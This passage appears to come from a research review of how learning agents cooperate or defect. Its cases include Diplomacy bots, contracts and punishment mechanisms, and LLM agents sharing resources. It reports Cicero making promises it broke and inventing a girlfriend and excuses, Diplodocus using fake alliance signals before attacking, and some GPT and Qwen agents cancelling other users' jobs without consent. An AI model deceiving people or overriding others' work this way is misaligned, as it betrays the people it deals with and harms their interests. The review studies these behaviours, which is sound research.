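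Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, which differed in the weights used in training, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled, and they received hourly pay to discourage them from colluding. The tournament also included two other agents, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best response to the imitated policy. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for their starting positions and the strength of their opponents.

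| Agent (50 games each) | Rank | Average score ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

The gap between DORA and the agents trained with human data is large, but the one between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. But in a larger test against a varied group of agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%.

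Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about how cooperative Diplodocus was. One rated Diplodocus-High low on ability to cooperate and called it "very much in it for itself", while another found it good at forming alliances but too slow to give up on a partner who was attacking it.

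*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a game in which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, played Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's. These orders had no tactical use, but human players commonly use them to propose an alliance. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left some territory exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The signal worked because Diplodocus used it as a human player would. This is one player's recollection of one game, but the attack is consistent with an agent that maximises its own score.

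### Cicero

In the full game, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent for this version that combines a form of piKL with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games.

The messages change the reference policy. If England agrees to withdraw a fleet, the reference policy predicts that it probably will, because people who write such messages often do. piKL then checks whether England would gain by breaking the agreement and adjusts the prediction. Cicero plans its own orders in response and gives the plan to the language model, which writes a message to match. Filters remove messages that contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

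Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that a particular game included an AI. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Since each game's scores add up to 100%, everything Cicero gained above an equal share came from the other six players.

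The human reference did little to stop Cicero from betraying an ally. Cicero chose the action with the highest value of

expected payoff + λ × ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Suppose a promise to an ally makes people 99% likely to support that ally and 1% likely to attack. If payoffs are shares of the final score, the difference in human probability offsets a payoff difference of 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. Cicero would attack if doing so raised its expected share by more than 1.4 percentage points.

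### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing games in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, attacked a player it had agreed to work with, and sent a message implying it had a girlfriend.

The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero's messages to match its plan at the time of writing, but Cicero recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message. Cicero can therefore make a promise that matches its plan and break it by the end of the turn. *AI Deception* also requires Cicero to keep the promise. The message about an invented girlfriend meets neither standard, because the plan covers only moves on the board.

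*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured Cicero's behaviour in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they were playing against a bot, and Cicero controlled the remaining powers. A program compared the moves that players promised with the orders they gave. The table combines counts from this comparison with the recipients' judgements. The per-player figures are averages per game.

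| | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages sent per player** | 205 | 107 |
| **Broken commitments per 100 messages** | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| **Broken commitments per player** | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **Messages that human recipients judged to be lies** | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| **Success rate when trying to persuade a person** | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it sent almost twice as many messages, so it broke nearly the same number per game. This comparison is rough because only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and the program could not detect a broken alliance unless the players had named specific moves. The recipients' judgements are no more reliable as a measure of lying, because people correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages they received from one another. The judgements do suggest that people trusted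 Cicero less than they trusted each other.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, apparently more through tactics than diplomacy. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, which they could not distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra describes a form of deception that would not appear in a count of broken promises. When Cicero planned to attack a player, an honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filters rejected every draft and Cicero sent nothing. If it still needed that player afterwards, it often apologised for not seeing their message in time. Zijlstra suggests that Cicero learned this excuse from people who used it after a silence. A policy that imitates human players can also reproduce the ways they mislead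 one another.

### A compatible partner can still be selfish

The same penalty works differently when the players share a goal. In the card game Hanabi, all players receive the same score, so an agent that is more compatible with its partners also raises the collective return. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that agents trained only to imitate people scored zero in 70.92% of three-player games. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play reduced this to 0.27%.

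Driving is in between, since drivers all want to avoid collisions but each has their own destination. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) both add a human reference policy to PPO, but they reverse piKL's order of the policies in the divergence. piKL's order heavily penalises actions that people almost never take, while the reverse order heavily penalises an agent for almost never doing something that people do, such as giving way at a junction where human drivers often would. Either order can teach an agent local customs, including any selfish ones.

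In Diplomacy, an owner who sets the penalty's weight to maximise the agent's own score has reason to keep some of the penalty, because human allies respond to familiar behaviour. The penalty brings no such benefit in a single round of the public goods game, so the same owner would set the weight to zero there. In the first section's example, where the reference policy contributes with probability 0.9, a player's probability of contributing falls from 0.88 at a weight of 1 to 0.42 at 0.1 and practically zero at 0.01.

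## Changing the rewards instead: contracts, gifts and punishment

A selfish owner drops the penalty in the public goods game because keeping the money still pays 0.25 more than contributing. Other methods leave the policy unconstrained and change the payoffs until that advantage disappears. The most direct is a contract, in which agents agree before the game to make payments that depend on their later actions.

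### A transfer larger than the temptation

The public goods game with all-or-nothing contributions is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players agree that anyone who keeps the money while the other contributes must pay the contributor 0.5. One player's payoffs then become:

| | Other player contributes | Other player keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes** | 1.5 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 |
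| **Player keeps the money** | 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 | 1 |

Contributing now pays 0.25 more whatever the other player does, so a selfish learner moves towards it. If both contribute, nobody pays anything.

Any transfer above 0.25 has this effect. In the notation used for Cleanup and Harvest, the transfer has to exceed both T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are 0.25 here. In a game where they differ, a transfer that exceeds only T − R would keep two cooperators cooperating, but wouldn't get two defectors to start.

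### Proposal, acceptance and play

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents choose such transfers themselves. They add two stages before the original game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which fixes how much reward the agents will transfer to one another under given conditions.
2. The other agents accept or reject it.
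3. The agents play. If they have a contract, the transfers change their rewards automatically. If not, they play the original game.

Each agent still maximises only its own return, at every stage.

In their main theorem, Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible collective return. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points the agents never reach, such as those after a rejected offer. The result holds when the agents can observe the game fully, contracts are binding, and the set of available contracts is rich enough.

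The public goods game shows why a selfish proposer would choose an efficient contract. Without a contract, both players keep their money and get 1, so player 2 won't accept less than 1. The total payoff is at most 3, so player 1 can get at most 2, and only if both contribute. Player 1 can get 2 by proposing that player 2 pay 0.5 if both contribute, and that anyone who keeps the money while the other contributes pay 1. Contributing is then best for both players, and they end up with 2 and 1. The proposer maximises the total because it receives everything above what the other player could get without a contract.

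By the same argument, player 2 gains nothing from cooperating, although it contributes as much as player 1. The player who makes the proposal keeps the whole gain. The main weakness is therefore that the theorem guarantees a high collective return but not a fair division of it.

Full observability is also a strong assumption. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to games that agents observe only in part. In these games, a richer set of contracts still leads to higher welfare, though not necessarily to the best possible outcome. A richer set also gives learners more contracts to explore, so the paper introduces a training method to help with this.

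Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, with five runs each. They found that standard learning algorithms reached socially optimal behaviour once contracts were available. However, they had designed the available contracts by hand for each game, so the agents had to choose good terms within a suitable type of contract but didn't have to work out which behaviour to reward.

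### Contracts that agents write themselves

Language models can write contracts in words, which allows a harder test. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five models, one of them in two settings, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas in every combination. Each player proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

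Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Without any mechanism, the average payoff was 0.07. With contracts, it was 0.80, higher than with a mediator that acts for the players (0.70) or repeated play with the same partner (0.59). In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In a game about trust, most models' contracts did this only 50–67% of the time.

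They also simulated a population in which the better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. This selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, but raised it to almost 1 with contracts. Pressure to maximise individual payoffs therefore strengthened cooperation when contracts were available, as one would expect if the contracts had removed the temptation to defect.

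The gains were unequal before this selection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning, scored 1.14, more than it would have got under full cooperation, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. A score above 1 is possible only if another player gets less than it would under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Their theorem is weaker than that of Christoffersen and colleagues. It shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium. One player's acceptance changes nothing if another player rejects the contract. This problem does not arise with one proposer and one responder, because the responder alone decides whether the contract takes effect.

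### When promises make things worse

Contracts can also backfire if players don't need one another's consent. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on two drivers heading towards each other.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

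The total reward is highest, at 3, when only driver 1 swerves. But suppose driver 1 makes a binding promise to pay 20 to driver 2 only in that case. Swerving while driver 2 goes straight would then give driver 1 −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 will therefore go straight, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls to 2.

Geffner and colleagues' solution limits changes in payment commitments much as a trust region limits changes in policy. Players commit to payments in small steps, each capped at a fixed size, and continue only if everyone agrees. The cap is small enough that no single step can destroy the equilibrium the players would fall back on, so anyone who tries to exploit the process ends up with that worse outcome. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division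 of the maximum total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. They acknowledge that players may not find such an agreement.

A simpler contract specifies shares of reward instead of actions. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let agents commit before the game to give one another a share of their future rewards. They calculate the largest share that agents can keep while making cooperation each agent's best choice. In the two-player public goods game, as with partial reward sharing, contributing becomes worthwhile once a player weights the other's payoff more than a third as much as its own, so each player must give away more than a quarter of its payoff. If both contribute, the gifts cancel and each still gets 1.5. This contract requires somebody to verify rewards instead of actions. Willis and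 colleagues find that the required share depends strongly on how agents affect one another, and that in some large groups agents would have to give away almost everything.

### Preferences built into the agents

A developer can also change an agent's rewards without payments between agents. For example, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used inequity aversion, a penalty for unequal rewards. In the public goods game, a player who keeps the money while the other contributes ends up 1 ahead, so penalizing that lead with a weight above 0.25 makes contributing the better response to a contributor. But a player who contributes alone ends up 1 behind, and a penalty for being behind makes contributing even less attractive when the other player keeps the money. Two players who dislike inequality can therefore continue to keep their money, since their payoffs are equal and incur no penalty.

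Concern for the other player's reward can solve this. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine it with a preference for equality in the formula

(α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A lower α means more altruism, and a lower ρ means a greater dislike of inequality. With the settings used in Cleanup, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, a player of the public goods game values contributing at 1.5 and keeping the money at 0.98 if the other player contributes. If the other player keeps the money, contributing is worth 1.38 and keeping is worth 1. Contributing is now better in both cases.

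Wei and colleagues tested this with two agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for agents with inequity aversion alone. In the ordinary version, the figures were six and three. In the harder version, sharing the work also raised the total reward to about twice that of the inequity-averse agents.

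These preferences change what the agent learns from, but not what its owner receives. If the other player is selfish, a player with the combined preferences still contributes, and its owner gets 0.75 instead of 1. Willis and colleagues argue more generally that self-interested owners may have no rational reason to adopt built-in motives. Such preferences therefore have the same weakness as a divergence penalty that an owner can remove.

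### Gifts and incentives between agents

Gifting gives each agent an extra action that transfers some of its reward to another. Unlike a transfer under a contract, a gift doesn't depend on a binding agreement about what the recipient will do. In a single round, a gift lowers the giver's reward and brings nothing back, so a selfish agent doesn't give. Christoffersen and colleagues note that gifting therefore can't change a game's equilibria, although it can affect which equilibrium agents learn.

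Other methods make the exchange a fixed part of training, but then the size of the incentive matters. Altmann and colleagues examine an older method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In a prisoner's dilemma, the token has to be worth at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. This minimum is 0.25 in the public goods game. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the dilemma the same but raises the minimum to 2.5, so a token of 0.25 would no longer resolve it.

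Their own method, DRIVE, calculates the incentive from differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the number it received. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward. Suppose one player keeps the money and reports a reward of 1.75 to a contributor whose average reward is 0.75. The reply is −1, so the first player learns from a reward of 0.75 and the contributor from 1.75.

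The two players have swapped payoffs, so contributing is the better choice however the payoffs are scaled. In Altmann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a method that learns how much to reward others cooperated under the original payoffs but not the rescaled ones. DRIVE cooperated under both. However, a player that stays silent keeps its 1.75, so DRIVE works only if players report their rewards honestly.

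### Punishment

Punishment can deter defection without a prior agreement, but someone has to give up reward to punish. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game with five players. Each contribution of 1 becomes 3 and is split equally among the players, so a contributor loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a non-contributor δ, contributing gives the higher reward when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1.

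In the experiments, fines had to be larger than calculated. All agents contributed at fines of 0.3 or more, even when punishing cost the punisher as much as 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they all contributed only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. The calculation assumes that all four players punish every time, whereas the agents punish less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced defection.

Each agent has to work out which actions deserve a fine. Tang and colleagues train a separate network to identify the actions of others that would most reduce the agent's own reward. Without this network, the total reward in a coin-collecting game fell from 24.6 to almost zero. Removing the rule that adapts the probability of punishment changed the total by less than 0.2% in all four games they tested. But these totals leave out the cost of punishing, so they can't show whether the rule reduced that cost.

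A built-in formula, rather than the agent's own choice, determines whether each agent punishes. A selfish owner would do better by switching it off and relying on the others to deter defection. If every owner did this, nobody would punish and agents would again gain by defecting. Peer punishment is therefore another public good, with the same temptation to free ride.

### Steering what others learn

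Opponent shaping requires neither payments nor a separate punishment action. An agent takes into account that the others are learning, and acts so as to influence what they learn. Duque and colleagues used a version called Advantage Alignment in the climate investment game from the first section, after making it a real dilemma. Each agent replaces its own advantage with

own advantage + w × sum of the other agents' advantages

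The weight w is proportional to the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. If the agent has been doing better than expected, w is positive and the agent favours actions that help the others. If it has been doing worse, w is negative and the agent favours actions that harm them. The agent thus rewards and punishes others through its ordinary actions.

Agents trained this way ended with the highest total wealth and spent the least on slowing climate change. They spent mainly when climate risk was rising, and shared the cost. Agents trained on the summed rewards no longer found the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, perhaps because of the credit-assignment problem.

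The success may be partly due to an effect early in training that is less strategic than the name suggests. The agents' value estimates lag behind their improving policies, so outcomes are usually better than expected and w tends to be positive. Duque and colleagues show that the agents then learn partly from the summed reward, which helps them avoid selfish equilibria.

The experiment doesn't show that one shaping agent could make independent, selfish learners cooperate. All companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, so each agent learned alongside copies of itself. The ordinary PPO agents had separate parameters because sharing them made PPO perform worse. The formula also uses estimates of the other agents' advantages, which require information about their rewards.

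### Incentives against constraints

Once a contract is in force, an owner who can freely retrain an agent still has no reason to make it defect. Under the transfer of 0.5, a player who stops contributing while the other continues lowers its payoff from 1.5 to 1.25. By contrast, a player who dropped the divergence penalty in the first section raised its payoff from 1.44 to 1.66. Suggestion Sharing and FCGrad also leave owners with an incentive to make their agents defect, because they change how agents learn but not what owners gain from defection.

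Contracts, however, depend on observing what agents do. If an observer detects only half of all defections, the transfer in the public goods game has to exceed 0.5. If the observer detects one in ten, it has to exceed 2.5, which is more than any player can earn. A defector may then be unable to pay, and a wrongly accused cooperator would owe just as much. In Cleanup, the parties would also have to define the right action to pay for. Waste removal is easy to count, but an agent paid for it might clean where it does little good.

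The best argument for a divergence constraint is that a reference policy can include behaviour that nobody knows how to write into a contract, such as the human conventions used by the Diplomacy agents. The constraint requires no bargaining, so no agent can take the whole gain by being the one who proposes the terms. Contracts also need an outside enforcer. If that enforcer already controls how all the agents train, as a single developer does, imposing the constraint directly may be simpler than arranging payments.

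When the agents have separate owners, contracts again have the advantage. An authority enforcing a constraint on training would need continuing access to every owner's training process, because one undisclosed update could remove the penalty. Enforcing a contract requires only that the authority can observe the agents' behaviour and collect payments.

An authority could also combine the two approaches by charging owners real money for their agents' divergence from a reference policy. With the reference that contributes with probability 0.9 and a charge of 1 per unit of divergence, the owner of an agent that contributes with probability 0.88 would pay about 0.002. The owner of an agent that never contributes would pay 2.30, turning the 1.66 gained by defecting into a loss of 0.64. Owners would then have a selfish reason to keep the constraint, but the authority would have to estimate each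 agent's policy from its actions, which is difficult when the same situation rarely occurs twice.

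## Language-model agents that act for different users

The owner of a language-model assistant sets much of its policy by choosing a model and telling it in plain words what to pursue. The owner can change those instructions at any time, so an instruction to cooperate lasts only as long as the owner wants it to.

### Users who copy whoever earns more

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated users who can change their instructions. They used three 20-round games in which players chose each round whether to cooperate or defect, knowing only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

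- In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 doubles and the whole group shares it equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 either way.
- In the shared stock game, players harvest a resource that regrows. Defectors harvest twice as much as cooperators, and if everyone defects in the same round, nothing is left to regrow.

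Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the strategies. Each model received either a Collective instruction, with words such as "prosocial", or a Selfish one, then described a strategy in words and turned it into code. Every player ran its own program and kept its own payoff, so their interests still conflicted, unlike in Gallego's Cleanup experiments, where one program controlled all ten agents.

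Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. Every few games, each user compared payoffs with another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total reward, scaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared stock |
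|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare, groups of 4** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Welfare, groups of 64** | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| **Users with a Collective instruction, groups of 4** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Users with a Collective instruction, groups of 64** | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In large groups, cooperation almost disappeared. The 23% score in the collective risk game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if everyone defected.

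Part of the reason is that a contributor in the public goods game gets back half of each contribution in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Also, if half of all users have a Collective instruction, 6% of groups of four consist entirely of Collective players, while practically no groups of 64 do. These all-Collective groups earn a lot, so other users copy their members.

Cooperation declined even though users didn't always copy those with higher payoffs. A user with the lowest possible payoff who met one with the highest would copy them with a probability of only 0.73. When Willis and colleagues made users more responsive to payoffs, the share of Collective instructions generally fell further. But the agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate or sign contracts, and in *CoopEval* contracts had reversed the effect of a similar selection process.

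In the shared stock game, groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare even when all of them had a Collective instruction.

### One assistant for everyone, or one for each user

These games isolate the conflict of interests but leave out the work that assistants do. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents realistic tasks in four settings with a shared resource:

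- researchers whose jobs draw on one overnight computing budget, which is too small for all of them
- programmers who each want a fix merged before a software release
- patients who need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic
- groups of people who order food or book lodging together.

In each setting, they compared a single agent that served all the users with a team that had one agent per user. The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another. For the budget and the release, the figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

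| | Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release** | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. When the agents sharing the computing budget couldn't send messages, Opus 5's results fell to 7% and Sonnet 5's to 2%.

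The groups did worse with separate agents, but greed explains only part of this. In the largest teams sharing a computing budget, most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. At the clinic, many agents offered a waiting list or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. When the facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had learned everything it needed to know about the patient's urgency.

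Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the total value doesn't show how well the agents treated individual users.

The remedies that worked also suggest that conflicting interests weren't the main problem. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, both above the single agent. For the software release, they gave the agents the manager's order of priorities and had a team lead announce which fix to leave out. This raised the result to 97% for both models, although with only five runs per scenario.

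These remedies assume that the agents comply. The programmer whose fix is left out has a reason to delete the instruction, and none of the experiments let a user delete it.

Using one agent for everyone would avoid conflicting rewards between agents, but users would have to trust whoever runs it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that agents controlled by large platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want users to control their own agents.

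### Penalising what a policy does

If users keep separate agents, developers can still try to train each agent to behave well towards the others. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose training a language model to maximise

payoff − λ₁ × exploitability − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × externality

The weights λ₁ to λ₃ differ between games. The three penalties are:

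- **Exploitability:** how much more than a fair payoff scripted adversaries earn against the agent.
- **Collusion:** how often the agent joins a partner in harmful coordination, such as keeping bids low in an auction.
- **Externality:** the wider harm, such as the shortfall from the best total payoff in a prisoner's dilemma or the rate at which negotiations break down.

These penalties all depend on payoffs and behaviour, not on the distance between policies, so a policy can change a great deal without any penalty if its results stay the same. A separate term limits distance from the model as it was before this stage of training. It applies only to sampled actions that have become more probable, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability.

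The model had first learned from examples of scripted strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, 27% of those examples came from a strategy that always defects, so the reference policy is not cooperative.

An owner has a selfish reason to accept the exploitability penalty, because it protects the agent from adversaries. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so the penalty on its own favours defecting. The other two penalties make an agent give up private gains for others, so an owner free to choose would set both weights to zero.

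It is also unclear whether the penalties affected training. The algorithm scores each attempt at a game by comparing its reward with the average over several attempts. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, they score +1 and −1 before scaling. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from both rewards also lowers the average by 2, so the scores don't change. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they calculate exploitability separately for each attempt. But their printed algorithm calculates one total penalty and subtracts it from every attempt's reward, so it cancels out. If the code works the same way, the agents learned only from their payoffs and the limit on distance.

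The only ablation compares scoring whole episodes with scoring each round separately in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploitability was 0.33 ± 0.02 with whole-episode scoring and 0.312 ± 0.011 with per-round scoring, so the ranges overlap. Arumugam and colleagues didn't remove any of the three penalties or train a model on payoff alone for comparison, so the ablation doesn't show what the penalties contribute.

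In the prisoner's dilemma, training reduced the adversaries' lead over Qwen 3.5-4B from 5.00 to 1.25 but left their lead over Gemma 4 unchanged. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, training eliminated the adversaries' lead over Qwen by step 75, but by the end the lead had grown to 0.85, higher than at the start. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the increase to drift from the reference, even though they used a stronger distance penalty in this game.

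The tests include opponents that ignore every constraint, such as a player that always defects. These opponents are scripted and never learn, so the tests show whether the trained agent can protect itself, but not whether it can lead a selfish learner to cooperate.

### Choosing one convention through randomness

Even agents with a common goal can fail if they expect different ways of working together. One may split a task into parts while another waits for a debate. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, address this by rewarding each agent for keeping its policy somewhat random. Each agent maximises

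expected return + α × entropy

Entropy is −Σ p ln p over the probabilities of the agent's actions, and is highest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α, called the temperature, can differ between agents and situations.

This is a policy-divergence constraint in another form, because entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a policy that chooses every action equally often. The best policy therefore follows piKL's formula from the Diplomacy section, with uniform choice in place of human play. With two actions, the log-odds of choosing one equal the difference between its expected payoff and the other's, divided by α.

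Xie and colleagues show how this selects an equilibrium using a game in which two players choose L or R. Each player gets 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. Without the entropy term, the game has two stable equilibria, both choosing L and both choosing R, and an unstable one in which the players choose at random.

If each player chooses L with probability x, L is worth x on average and R is worth 0.7(1 − x). An equilibrium must therefore satisfy

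ln( x / (1 − x) ) = (1.7x − 0.7) / α

At low temperatures this equation has three solutions, but above about 0.26 only the one near L remains. The table shows that solution.

| Temperature α | Number of equilibria | Probability of L | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Randomness removes the outcome at R because a player who expects some random choices does better with L. But it also causes mismatches, so the payoff falls as the temperature rises.

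The remaining equilibrium can be the worse one. If a player who chooses R alone gets 0.6 instead of nothing, L becomes the riskier choice. At a temperature of 0.2, the only equilibrium then has both players choosing R 96% of the time, although they would earn more if both chose L.

Entropy also doesn't solve a social dilemma. The public goods game from the first section has only one equilibrium at any temperature, and players contribute less than half the time. At a temperature of 1, they contribute with probability 0.44, the same as under the first section's fixed reference of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.08.

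Xie and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a constant that measures how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's policies. They checked this condition directly only in a text version of the card game Hanabi, where it held after about 20 rounds of training. Estimating the constant for whole language models would take too much computation, so in the larger tests they tracked the divergence of each policy from its previous version and from the original model, and rejected updates that moved a policy too far from the original.

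Fine-tuning in these tests used temperatures of 0.01 and 0.1. In the L and R game, three equilibria remain at both temperatures, so the entropy term may have been too weak to leave only one in the larger tasks. The method still raised accuracy on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. It beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points when the models stayed fixed and only their settings changed, and by 8.5 points with fine-tuning. All the agents worked on the same task, so these gains are evidence about coordination within a team, not about agents whose users have conflicting goals.

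### One reward for a whole organisation

A developer who trains the whole team can also give every agent the same reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this in *Avalon-M1* with a 120-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with different instructions. The agents communicate through a message board and share files.

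Training works as follows:

1. Sixteen organisations attempt the same task within a time limit.
2. The algorithm adds up all the rewards that each organisation's agents earned.
3. It compares each total with the others to get one advantage for the whole organisation.
4. It applies this advantage to every token that any agent in the organisation wrote.

A specialist that did nothing useful therefore gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. This is the credit-assignment problem from Cleanup, but the model learned anyway. Training used hundreds of groups of attempts per update, which may have helped average out undeserved credit. The time limit, which rose from two to just over five hours, gave the organisations a reason to divide the work.

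Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, organisations with up to eight specialists outscored a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and their average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The score on advanced mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but the score on a test of work with a computer terminal fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

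Much of this gain came from using more computation. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long. The organisation's clearest benefit is therefore speed. None of these comparisons changes the agents' rewards, so they can't show how much the collective advantage contributed.

Zarov and colleagues also tested the model on games that weren't part of its training, to see whether it had become more cooperative in general. The table shows the results at different points in training.

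| | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution to a public good** | about half | 81% | 31% | about half |
| **The same, when players can punish** | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

In another game, eight agents each choose between a safe reward and a larger one that they receive only if at least six choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56%. The agents more often mentioned the risk that others wouldn't join in, but they didn't describe their choices in more selfish terms.

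Training on a collective reward therefore didn't produce lasting cooperation. Where punishment reduced the payoff from defecting, contributions stayed high throughout. If a developer rents such a model to separate users, the collective training is a weak guarantee that each user's agent will cooperate with the others.

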